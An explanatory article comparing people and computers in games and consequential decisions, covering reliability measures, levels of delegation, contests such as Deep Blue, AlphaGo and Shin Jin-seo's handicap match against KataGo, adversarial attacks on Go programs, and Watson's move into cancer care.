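# People versus computers in contests and high-stakes decisions: performance, reliability and the case for delegation

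## What does it mean to compare people and computers at making decisions?

Comparisons of people and computers measure how well each does the same task, usually to judge whether the computer should help with the task or take it over. Researchers have made such comparisons since at least the 1950s. They now cover board games, medical diagnosis, bail hearings, driving and the work of software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Computers beat the strongest human players at chess and many other games. Companies and governments also use computers in decisions where a mistake is far more serious than in a game, because it can injure someone or send them to prison.

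One of the designers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue said that a glitch made it play a random move in the first game of its 1997 match against the world champion Garry Kasparov. The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, retold the account. Deep Blue lost that game, but its programmers fixed the bug before the next one, and it won the match.

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted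 her path. Uber changed its software extensively afterwards, but those changes could not make up for her death in the way that a chess team can make up for a loss by fixing a bug and winning the next game.

### Measures of performance and failure

Average performance is how well a person or system does over a typical set of cases, such as a chess program winning 70 games out of 100. It is the easiest thing to measure, and most evaluations of AI agents concentrate on it, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

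The claim that a computer is better than people also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people and depends heavily on how they took the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about pictures. When participants saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 67% right. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, they got 81% right. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 beat the first score and only six beat the second, so whether the other seven were "superhuman" depended on how the people were tested. Of 101 reports introducing tests of this kind, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people who took the test. The 81% is not an upper limit on human ability either, since participants could not zoom in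 on small details.

A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, and small tests give wide ones. Intervals here are at the 95% level unless stated otherwise. The gap between glimpsing and searching was 14.0 percentage points, with an interval from 12.5 to 15.6. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap.

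A failure rate is the number of failures per decision, per hour or per mile, and it is meaningless without its unit. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A system that fails once in a million decisions can't be compared with that target until we know how many decisions it makes an hour. At a thousand an hour, it fails about once every 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks of continuous operation.

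Failures also come in two directions. A miss is a failure to flag a real case, and a false alarm flags a case that is not real. At a bail hearing, a judge who releases a defendant who then commits a crime has made a miss. A judge who demands cash bail from a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has raised a false alarm. Imai (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, weighs the two with a simple formula:

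loss = share of misses + *w* × share of false alarms

Here *w* is the harm of a false alarm relative to the harm of a miss. Suppose two decision-makers each judge 100 defendants. The first makes 4 misses and raises 10 false alarms, while the second makes 8 misses and raises 6 false alarms, so both are right 86 times. Someone who thinks a needless jailing is half as bad as a missed crime (*w* = 0.5) gets losses of 9 and 11 per 100 defendants and prefers the first. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad (*w* = 2) gets 24 and 20 and prefers the second. Their disagreement is about values, so the accuracy score cannot settle it. Imai used the formula to compare judges alone, judges with an algorithm's advice, and the algorithm alone, and the preference for judges over the algorithm also depended on how much harm was assigned to a false alarm. False alarms are also harder to count than misses, because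 nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system makes a thousand diagnoses with 80% confidence, about 800 of them should be right. To check calibration, testers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. Users tend to rely too much on an overconfident system and to check an underconfident one's work unnecessarily.

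All of these numbers hold only for the cases that produced them. A system's operating conditions are the range of situations it was built and tested for. Even an ordinary situation can fall outside that range. Fortune (2019) reported from the crash investigation that Uber's software was not designed to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg did. Worst-case performance is how a system does on the inputs that are hardest for it, including those an opponent chooses. A spam filter that stops 99% of ordinary spam may let through every message that a spammer has written to get past it.

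Reliability is the broadest of these terms. It means how dependably a system does its job under stated conditions, including how often, how predictably and how badly it fails. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry treat the idea, and found four recurring concerns:

- whether the system behaves the same way when someone runs it again under the same conditions
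- whether it holds up when conditions shift or a component fails
- whether it can signal that it is likely to be wrong
- how much harm its failures do

They built twelve measures on these four concerns. They consider capability separate from reliability, so a modest system can be very reliable within its limits. The measures cover natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so a system could do well on all twelve and still perform poorly in the worst case against an opponent.

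### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person approving each decision. It comes in degrees, which engineers have graded for decades. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and later researchers refined it, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The best-known version appears in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 1 the computer gives no help, and the other nine levels fall into four broad degrees.

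| Degree | Levels | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | 2–4 | Offers a full set of options, a short list or a single suggestion | Decides and acts |
| Acts with approval | 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person agrees | Approves each decision |
| Acts unless vetoed | 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Can stop the action in time |
| Acts alone | 7–10 | Acts, then reports always (7), on request (8), when it selects to (9) or never (10) | Watches, at most |

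Delegation in the strict sense begins at level 6, the first level at which the action goes ahead even if the person doesn't respond.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also pointed out that one system can be automated to different levels for gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The Tempe car's software watched the road, steered and controlled the speed by itself, but the designers had blocked it from emergency braking to lessen a collision and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking down toward her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Calling the car "self-driving" or "supervised" would obscure the arrangement that failed,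 in which the software did nearly all the driving and a person was responsible for emergency braking, which had to happen within seconds.

Software agents have prompted newer scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, grades agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver has less control than the word suggests, because the agent works by itself and turns to the user only when it gets stuck, reaches a risky step or meets a condition the user set beforehand. An agent may take hundreds of small steps in one task, most of them without approval. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

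### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a hospital is considering two programs, A and B, for setting drug doses. Each gets 99 of 100 doses right. A's wrong doses are off by a few percent and marked as doubtful, while B's are ten times too high and presented with full confidence.

Suppose also that this pattern holds over 10,000 patients, so that each program sets 100 wrong doses, and that A marks 500 doses as doubtful, including all 100 of its errors. A pharmacist who checks those 500 will catch every error, and the hospital can give the other 9,500 doses without checking them. B gives no such warning, so the pharmacist would have to check all 10,000 prescriptions to find its 100 overdoses, and the hospital would have delegated nothing. If the hospital skips the checks, 100 of A's patients get slightly wrong doses, while 100 of B's patients get a dose that may kill them.

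An accuracy score misses both differences. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an AI agent's accuracy doesn't show whether it fails predictably on certain tasks or just as often but at random, or whether an error is a harmless formatting slip or the deletion of files. They leave harm out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in would make a system look good even if it behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1%.

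Checking calibration would not expose B's flaw either. B reports 100% confidence in every dose and is right 99% of the time, so its confidence is off by only one percentage point. But because that confidence never varies, it doesn't help users pick out the bad doses. To be useful, confidence has to be lower on the answers that turn out wrong.

Whether A or B is fit for delegation depends on the task and on how thoroughly each has been tested. B's way of failing might be tolerable in a game. In the final of a chess tournament between AI models in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 blundered away its queen on move 12 and still beat xAI's Grok 4, The Spectator reported. The case for A is weaker than it looks if the hospital has tested it on only 100 patients. One failure in 100 gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of roughly 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. The hospital would also have seen only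 one of A's mistakes, and the next could be large and unmarked.

### Three questions that people often run together

People debating delegation often mix up three questions that need different evidence: whether the computer is better than people on average, whether anyone knows its failure rate, and whether that rate is acceptable for the intended use. Comparing averages requires a fair human baseline on the same cases. Estimating the failure rate requires enough cases from the conditions in which the system will work to give a narrow confidence interval, which can mean a very large number when failures are rare and deadly. Testing alone can't settle whether the rate is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm a failure does, who suffers it and whether anyone can undo it.

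A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. A new driving system might have fewer minor collisions per mile than human drivers but have driven far too few miles for its makers to know how often it causes fatal crashes. A missile-warning system might outperform human watchers and have a precisely measured rate of one false alarm a year. That rate is tolerable if the alarm wakes an officer, but not if it launches a weapon. Conversely, a program that translates restaurant menus can be worse than a human translator, with a known and rather high error rate, and still be good enough for ordering lunch.

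How people perform matters to the last question as well as the first. If the hospital's own staff make tenfold dosing errors in 2 patients out of 100, then rejecting B because its errors are terrible, and changing nothing else, would leave the hospital with twice as many of them.

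## What have contests between people and computers shown?

Computers have won most of the famous contests against people. But a score is hard to interpret without knowing how long each side could think, what hardware the computer ran on, how well each side could prepare, and whether either started with an advantage.

### Chess

Garry Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first a reigning world chess champion had lost to a computer at normal tournament speed. He then won three games and drew two to win the match 4–2, with draws counting as half a point each. An updated Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

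The conditions of the rematch remain controversial. IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, but he had no access to Deep Blue's recent ones. The rules let the programmers change the software between games. Kasparov suspected that a human player had helped the machine in the second game, which IBM denied. IBM then refused another match and dismantled the computer. Across the two matches, Kasparov outscored Deep Blue 6½–5½, although he faced a different version in each.

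The last major match took place in Bonn in November and December 2006, between Vladimir Kramnik, a later world champion, and Deep Fritz, a program running on a commercially available computer. The match conditions gave Kramnik much of what Kasparov had lacked. He received a copy of the program more than a month before the match, and he could see its display while it was playing from its library of opening moves. The programmers could update that library slightly during the match but could change nothing else. Kramnik still lost 4–2, drawing four games and losing two, one of them after he overlooked a checkmate in one move.

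The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. Since then grandmasters have mostly needed a handicap in their favor. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, a leading program, 5–1 in games that Komodo began without one of its knights.

### Go, and a victory with two extra stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by 4–1. Lee had predicted he would win in a landslide. Neither side had a handicap. Each had two hours a game and then three 60-second overtime periods, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. The Chinese champion Ke Jie lost 0–3 to AlphaGo the following year.

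Ten years after Lee's defeat, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo, a top Go program, 2–1 in a match in Seoul in July 2026. The conditions were very unequal, according to a Korean sports press report, *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026).

| Condition | Shin | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | Two stones already on the board | No stones |
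| Thinking time | Five hours, then 30 seconds a move | 20 seconds a move |
| Thinking during the opponent's turn | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Hardware | None | Four RTX 3090 graphics cards |

羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, is the source for the ban on thinking during Shin's turn. It valued the two stones at about 17 points of territory. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report on the deciding game, Shin had a lead of 18.5 points at the start and a 99% chance of winning.

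Even so, Shin lost the first game, on July 17, after unexpected early moves by KataGo unsettled him. He had hoped to win all three games but now thought even one win would be hard.

Two days later Shin changed his approach and chose an opening with a long, well-studied sequence of moves that filled much of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves and 4 hours 50 minutes.

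In the deciding game, on July 21, he avoided fights and built territory along the top and in the center. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 99%, and he won by 11.5 points in about 3 hours 20 minutes.

Shin's caution against KataGo made sense. The 羊城晚报 report observed that when a program starts a fight or leaves a threatened group of stones undefended, a human player has to assume it has already worked out a reply. So the best chance for a player who starts ahead is to keep the game quiet. KataGo still made up 12 to 14 points of its deficit in the second game and roughly 6 or 7 in the third. Those figures don't show what the margin would have been in an even game, because a player with a lead often gives up a few points to keep the game simple.

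Thinking time mattered as well as handicap stones. KataGo made about 150 moves in the second game, so at 20 seconds each it computed for at most 50 minutes of the 4 hours 50 minutes. Go programs generally play better when they can examine more positions, so more time or more graphics cards would have made KataGo a stronger opponent. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol said that after he retired he lost to AI even with two stones, but barely won a match in which the AI had a 20-second limit and he had unlimited time.

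An English-language headline, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out both the stones and the clock. A reader could easily conclude that people had caught up with Go programs. In fact Shin became the first professional to win two official games in a row against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. That was a real achievement, because KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals and few experts expected him to win the match. Whether he could win an even game is a separate matter, which the match did not test. (Some players have beaten strong Go programs without a handicap by exploiting blind spots in their play, but Shin did not use that method.)

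Handicaps also help measure the gap between a person and a program. If the program wins every even game, the results show only that it is much stronger. Organizers can estimate how large an advantage the person needs by adding stones or cutting the program's time until the two sides win about equally often. Shin's match suggests that two stones and several extra hours nearly close the gap between the best human player and KataGo on that hardware.

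### Poker and Stratego

Unlike chess and Go players, who can see the whole position, poker players can't see each other's cards, so they have to bluff and guess. Luck also affects every hand.

In January 2017 Libratus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of one-on-one Texas hold'em against four professionals. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes.) To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt each hand twice with the cards swapped, so that one professional held the cards that Libratus held against another. The professionals compared notes in the evenings to look for weaknesses in the program's play, and each night Libratus computed better replies to the bets they had been trying.

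Pluribus, a later program by the same two researchers, played at tables with five professionals in 2019. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 2.5 after the researchers used a statistical method to remove much of the luck. The 95% confidence interval is roughly zero to 10, so 10,000 hands were barely enough to show that Pluribus was winning.

Stratego involves far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, matched their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

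The conditions gave Niemeijer several advantages. He played the 20 games over three weeks, with time to rest and prepare between them. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. It had cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

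### Programming

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions, holds a yearly final with two divisions. In the heuristic division, programmers find the best solution they can to a problem too hard to solve perfectly. In the algorithm division, they write programs that must find exact answers quickly.

Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, narrowly won the heuristic final in 2025. He scored about 1.81 trillion points in ten hours and OpenAI's system scored 1.65 trillion, according to heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The system led for most of the contest and finished ahead of every other finalist. AtCoder gave all participants identical hardware, but Dębiak was tired because he had hardly slept during three days of competitions.

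Some months later, another AI agent, developed by the Japanese company Sakana AI, won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest with 804 participants. The company's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports a computing cost of $1,300.

OpenAI's system won both divisions of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that the system easily won the heuristic division, even though the organizers had chosen a problem that they expected to favor people. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score. To guard against programs tuned to the test data, the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) based the final ranking on inputs that had played no part in the provisional scores.

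In the algorithm final, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. No human finalist solved problem C or problem E. The system had not solved D or E after two hours and several attempts, and it needed about three hours for D, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system had no internet access, but it could use extra computing power during the contest. OpenAI sponsored the event. The scores compare the answers each side produced within the time limit, but not the cost of producing them.

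### Drone racing

Physical contests have been harder for computers. A racing drone, for example, has to cope with blurred camera images, air currents and imperfect motors. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich reported that its drone Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Eight of Swift's ten losses were due to collisions, four with its opponent and four with a gate, and it lost the other two because it was slower.

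Swift raced on a course the researchers set up themselves. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology raced in Abu Dhabi on a course built by the competition's organizers. It used a single forward-facing camera and beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament.

### Forecasting

The answers in forecasting contests depend on real events rather than a rulebook. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events and earn points for accuracy. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

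The result was closer when bots faced professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring but about 20 points a year before that.

The two results are compatible because the human baselines differ. The Cup compared AI systems with everyone who chose to enter, while Wilson's comparison used the combined forecasts of a selected team. AI now beats the first group of forecasters but not yet the second.

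### Turning a score into a rating gap

A score of 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws sounds decisive, but it's hard to compare with a result from another match. Chess organizations solve this with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The formula predicts a player's average score per game from the gap between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the ratings are equal, *d* is 0 and the expected score is ½. Solving the formula for *d* turns a score *s* into a rating gap:

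*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*))

Ataraxos scored 17 points in 20 games, or 85%. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a rating gap of about 300 points (400 × log₁₀(0.85/0.15)).

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 300 | 85% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The rating gap doesn't show how often a player wins, draws or loses. Ataraxos scored 85% by winning 75% of its games, drawing 20% and losing 5%, but a player who won 85% and lost 15% would get the same rating. Ataraxos's record would be far better for a decision in which a loss means a death.

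Ratings also depend on how much each new result changes them. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* is a number chosen by whoever runs the ratings. With *K* = 10, a player who loses with an expected score of 85% drops 8.5 points. With *K* = 40, the drop is 34 points, so recent games count for much more.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the choice of *K* can matter. They entered a program in the public rankings of an online war game, Generals.io, for two months. Its lead over the next-best player was almost the same with *K* = 10 (154 points) as with *K* = 40 (156 points), but the estimated chance that some other player was really at least as strong was 0.3% with *K* = 10 and 25% with *K* = 40.

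### How little a short match proves

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is one of the best-known results in AI, but five games are a very small sample. If AlphaGo had a fixed chance of winning each game and the games were independent, four wins in five give a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 28% to 99%.

If the program's true win rate were at the lower end of the interval, it would score 4–1 or better only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, it would score 4–1 or worse equally rarely. In Elo terms, the interval runs from about 160 points weaker than Lee to about 900 points stronger. If two players were exactly equal, a given side would win 4–1 or 5–0 in 19% of matches (6 in 32).

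Longer records narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many games. The intervals below depend on the same assumptions.

| Contest | Wins | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shin against KataGo, with handicap | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| Swift against three drone pilots | 15 of 25 | 39% to 79% |
| Generals.io program against one of the two top-rated players | 32 of 50 | 49% to 77% |
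| Generals.io program against the other | 189 of 256 | 68% to 79% |
| Generals.io program, all rated games | 946 of 1,147 | 80% to 85% |

Shin's 2–1 result is compatible with almost any difference in strength between the two sides. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win a three-game match 22% of the time. Even 50 games left some doubt about whether the Generals.io program was better than one of its two strongest opponents.

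Ataraxos did better in 20 games because its result was so lopsided. It won 15 of the 16 games that weren't draws. If the players were equal, a given side would do at least that well about once in 3,900 tries. The size of its lead is much less certain. A rough interval for its true score is 72% to 98%, which is a lead of about 160 to 700 Elo points.

None of these calculations is exact, because people learn, tire and get discouraged during a match. Sokota and colleagues note that Niemeijer could adapt from game to game, so the games were not independent. Shin clearly played the second game differently because he had lost the first. If the programmers can also change the software between games, as Deep Blue's could, the match doesn't test a single fixed system.

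Researchers were right to conclude that AlphaGo was stronger than the best people, because they had more evidence than one match. A later version won all 60 of its fast online games against top professionals around the start of 2017. That record alone gives a 95% confidence interval for its win rate of about 94% to 100%. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie a few months later.

### What contests leave out

Losing a game usually does little harm. The Generals.io program lost more than one rated game in six and still finished first in every weekly ranking. Ataraxos lost one game in 20 without damage to its reputation. A program that chose the wrong drug for one patient in 20 could do serious harm. Most contests also count every loss the same, whether the loser fell half a point short or played a move that no beginner would make.

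The rules of a game are fixed and known. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator of Generals.io by replaying 10,000 real games in it, and the simulated board matched the real one on every square at every turn. A hospital cannot simulate its patients this exactly. New diseases appear, staff change how they record symptoms, and a system may face situations its designers did not anticipate.

A game ends with a result that both sides accept, usually within hours. Forecasters have to wait for events, but they eventually learn whether they were right. For many consequential decisions, such as jailing a defendant before trial, it never becomes clear whether the decision was right.

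Finally, a program can play a game as often as its makers can pay for. The Generals.io simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor, which is more than 50,000 games' worth, since the program's practice games last about 730 turns. A program can lose millions of practice games before it plays a person, and its makers can test it again after every change. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to help with other strategic decisions if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator for them. People can build a game simulator from the rules alone, but a simulator of city traffic has to reproduce what real drivers and pedestrians do, including behavior so rare that nobody has recorded it.

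## Why can a system that beats champions still fail badly?

A Go program that plays millions of practice games against itself trains mostly on the positions that its own style of play produces. It can therefore play well on average but fail badly in positions it has hardly ever encountered. Even an exact simulator doesn't help if the practice games never reach those positions. Go offers unusually good evidence on the gap between average and worst-case performance, because researchers have searched for a leading program's worst positions and then tried to repair the weakness they found.

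### Lee Sedol's fourth game

AlphaGo won the first three games of its 2016 match against Lee. Lee was behind in the fourth game when he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones at move 78. AlphaGo's calculations had not covered the move, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), and the program made a string of elementary mistakes before it resigned.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said at the time that AlphaGo made a mistake in its reply at move 79. The program then estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that estimate did not drop sharply until around move 87. Later analysis suggested that the right reply would have kept AlphaGo ahead in the game, which it lost. But a single game could not show whether an opponent could cause such a failure at will.

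### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that a program trained solely to beat KataGo could do so. This program, the attacker, started from random play and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, moving from early, weak versions to stronger ones as its win rate rose. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Like any other player, it could only place stones or pass during a game.

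The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with one hand-written rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched program.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the second attacker found a much deeper weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting they judged much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

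The attacker plays Go badly. It earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server, and one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they rank players in a single order, so any player rated above KataGo must also be rated above the people KataGo beats.

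### The ring

In Go, stones of one color that touch along the lines of the board form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a group in the shape of a ring, with the attacker's stones both inside and outside it. In this simplified example, X marks KataGo's stones and O the attacker's:

```
. . . . . . . . .
. O O O A O O O .
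. O X X X X X O .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X O B O X O .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X X X X X O .
. O O O O O O O .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The only empty point next to the ring is A. If the attacker plays there, it captures all 16 stones. If KataGo moves first, it can play at B and capture the eight stones inside, because B is the only empty point next to them. The ring is then safe because it has plenty of room.

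In real games, the rings are larger and less tidy, and KataGo's last chance to save them comes earlier. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. Then, over a hundred moves or more, the attacker surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189 with moves that a person with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

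The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. In a position from a real game, the researchers broke the ring by changing the color of one stone. This moved the score by at most one point and did not affect the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won more than 90% of the time, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat almost anyone. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, played normally and received two stones in his match, although the versions and hardware differed.

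More thinking time helps KataGo but doesn't remove the weakness. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 84%) when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers then let KataGo examine a billion positions in each of five positions it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

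A second program would not have been a good safeguard either, because the same trick works against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and other strong Go programs. In a correlated failure like this, many copies of a system, or a system and its checker, fail on the same case for the same reason. If a hospital or bank used one program to check another with the same weakness, both could give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

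### Three attempts at a repair

The weakness looked fixable once it was public, since amateurs who know about the ring attack can defend against it virtually every time. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a defense that stops only known attacks is of little use against an attacker who can adapt.

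KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defense. From December 2022, he had a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, start from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but new attackers still won. One of them found a trick without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions keeps it from recovering. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, even when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, a superhuman setting.

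For the second defense, the researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. Each new KataGo learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time at a moderate search setting, but each new attacker used a different kind of ring. The differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned about one kind of ring to the next.

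The third defense changed the neural network's design. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means it combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which breaks down on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals but was still vulnerable to the ring attack.

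| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
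| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others, since that attacker took more compute to train than its victim. The defenses also helped somewhat. Another attacker, trained separately against the arms-race program, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The arms race also weakened the program in ordinary play. The original, undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

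Tseng and colleagues find these results discouraging because Go should be an easy case. The program is far better than any human, an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves to choose from, and better defense doesn't conflict with the goal of winning. They see two obstacles. Programs generalize poorly from the attacks they have trained on to close variants, and training against copies of themselves provides too little variety. Stopping any fixed attack takes little computing, but in the arms race, finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as the defense did. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, as might training against varied opponents or using a defense that keeps learning during an attack.

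Later work has reduced this weakness but not eliminated it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. But those were old attacks, and KataGo's first defense had also done well until someone trained a new attacker. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but better average performance is little evidence of better handling of circular groups. David Wu listed these groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

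### Watson after the quiz show

KataGo's failures occur in Go, the game it was built for, whereas Watson's problem was that IBM moved it from the quiz show Jeopardy! into medicine.

In February 2011, Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. It also famously answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Its confidence in that answer was low and it had bet only $947, so the mistake hardly mattered.

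IBM then turned to cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started building an advisory system on Watson in 2012. University of Texas System auditors found in 2016 that the center had spent about $62 million on outside contractors for the project, that doctors were not using the system to treat patients, and that the system did not work with the hospital's new electronic records. The auditors examined contracts and spending and expressly did not judge the science, so their report is good evidence that the project failed but not that the system gave bad medical advice.

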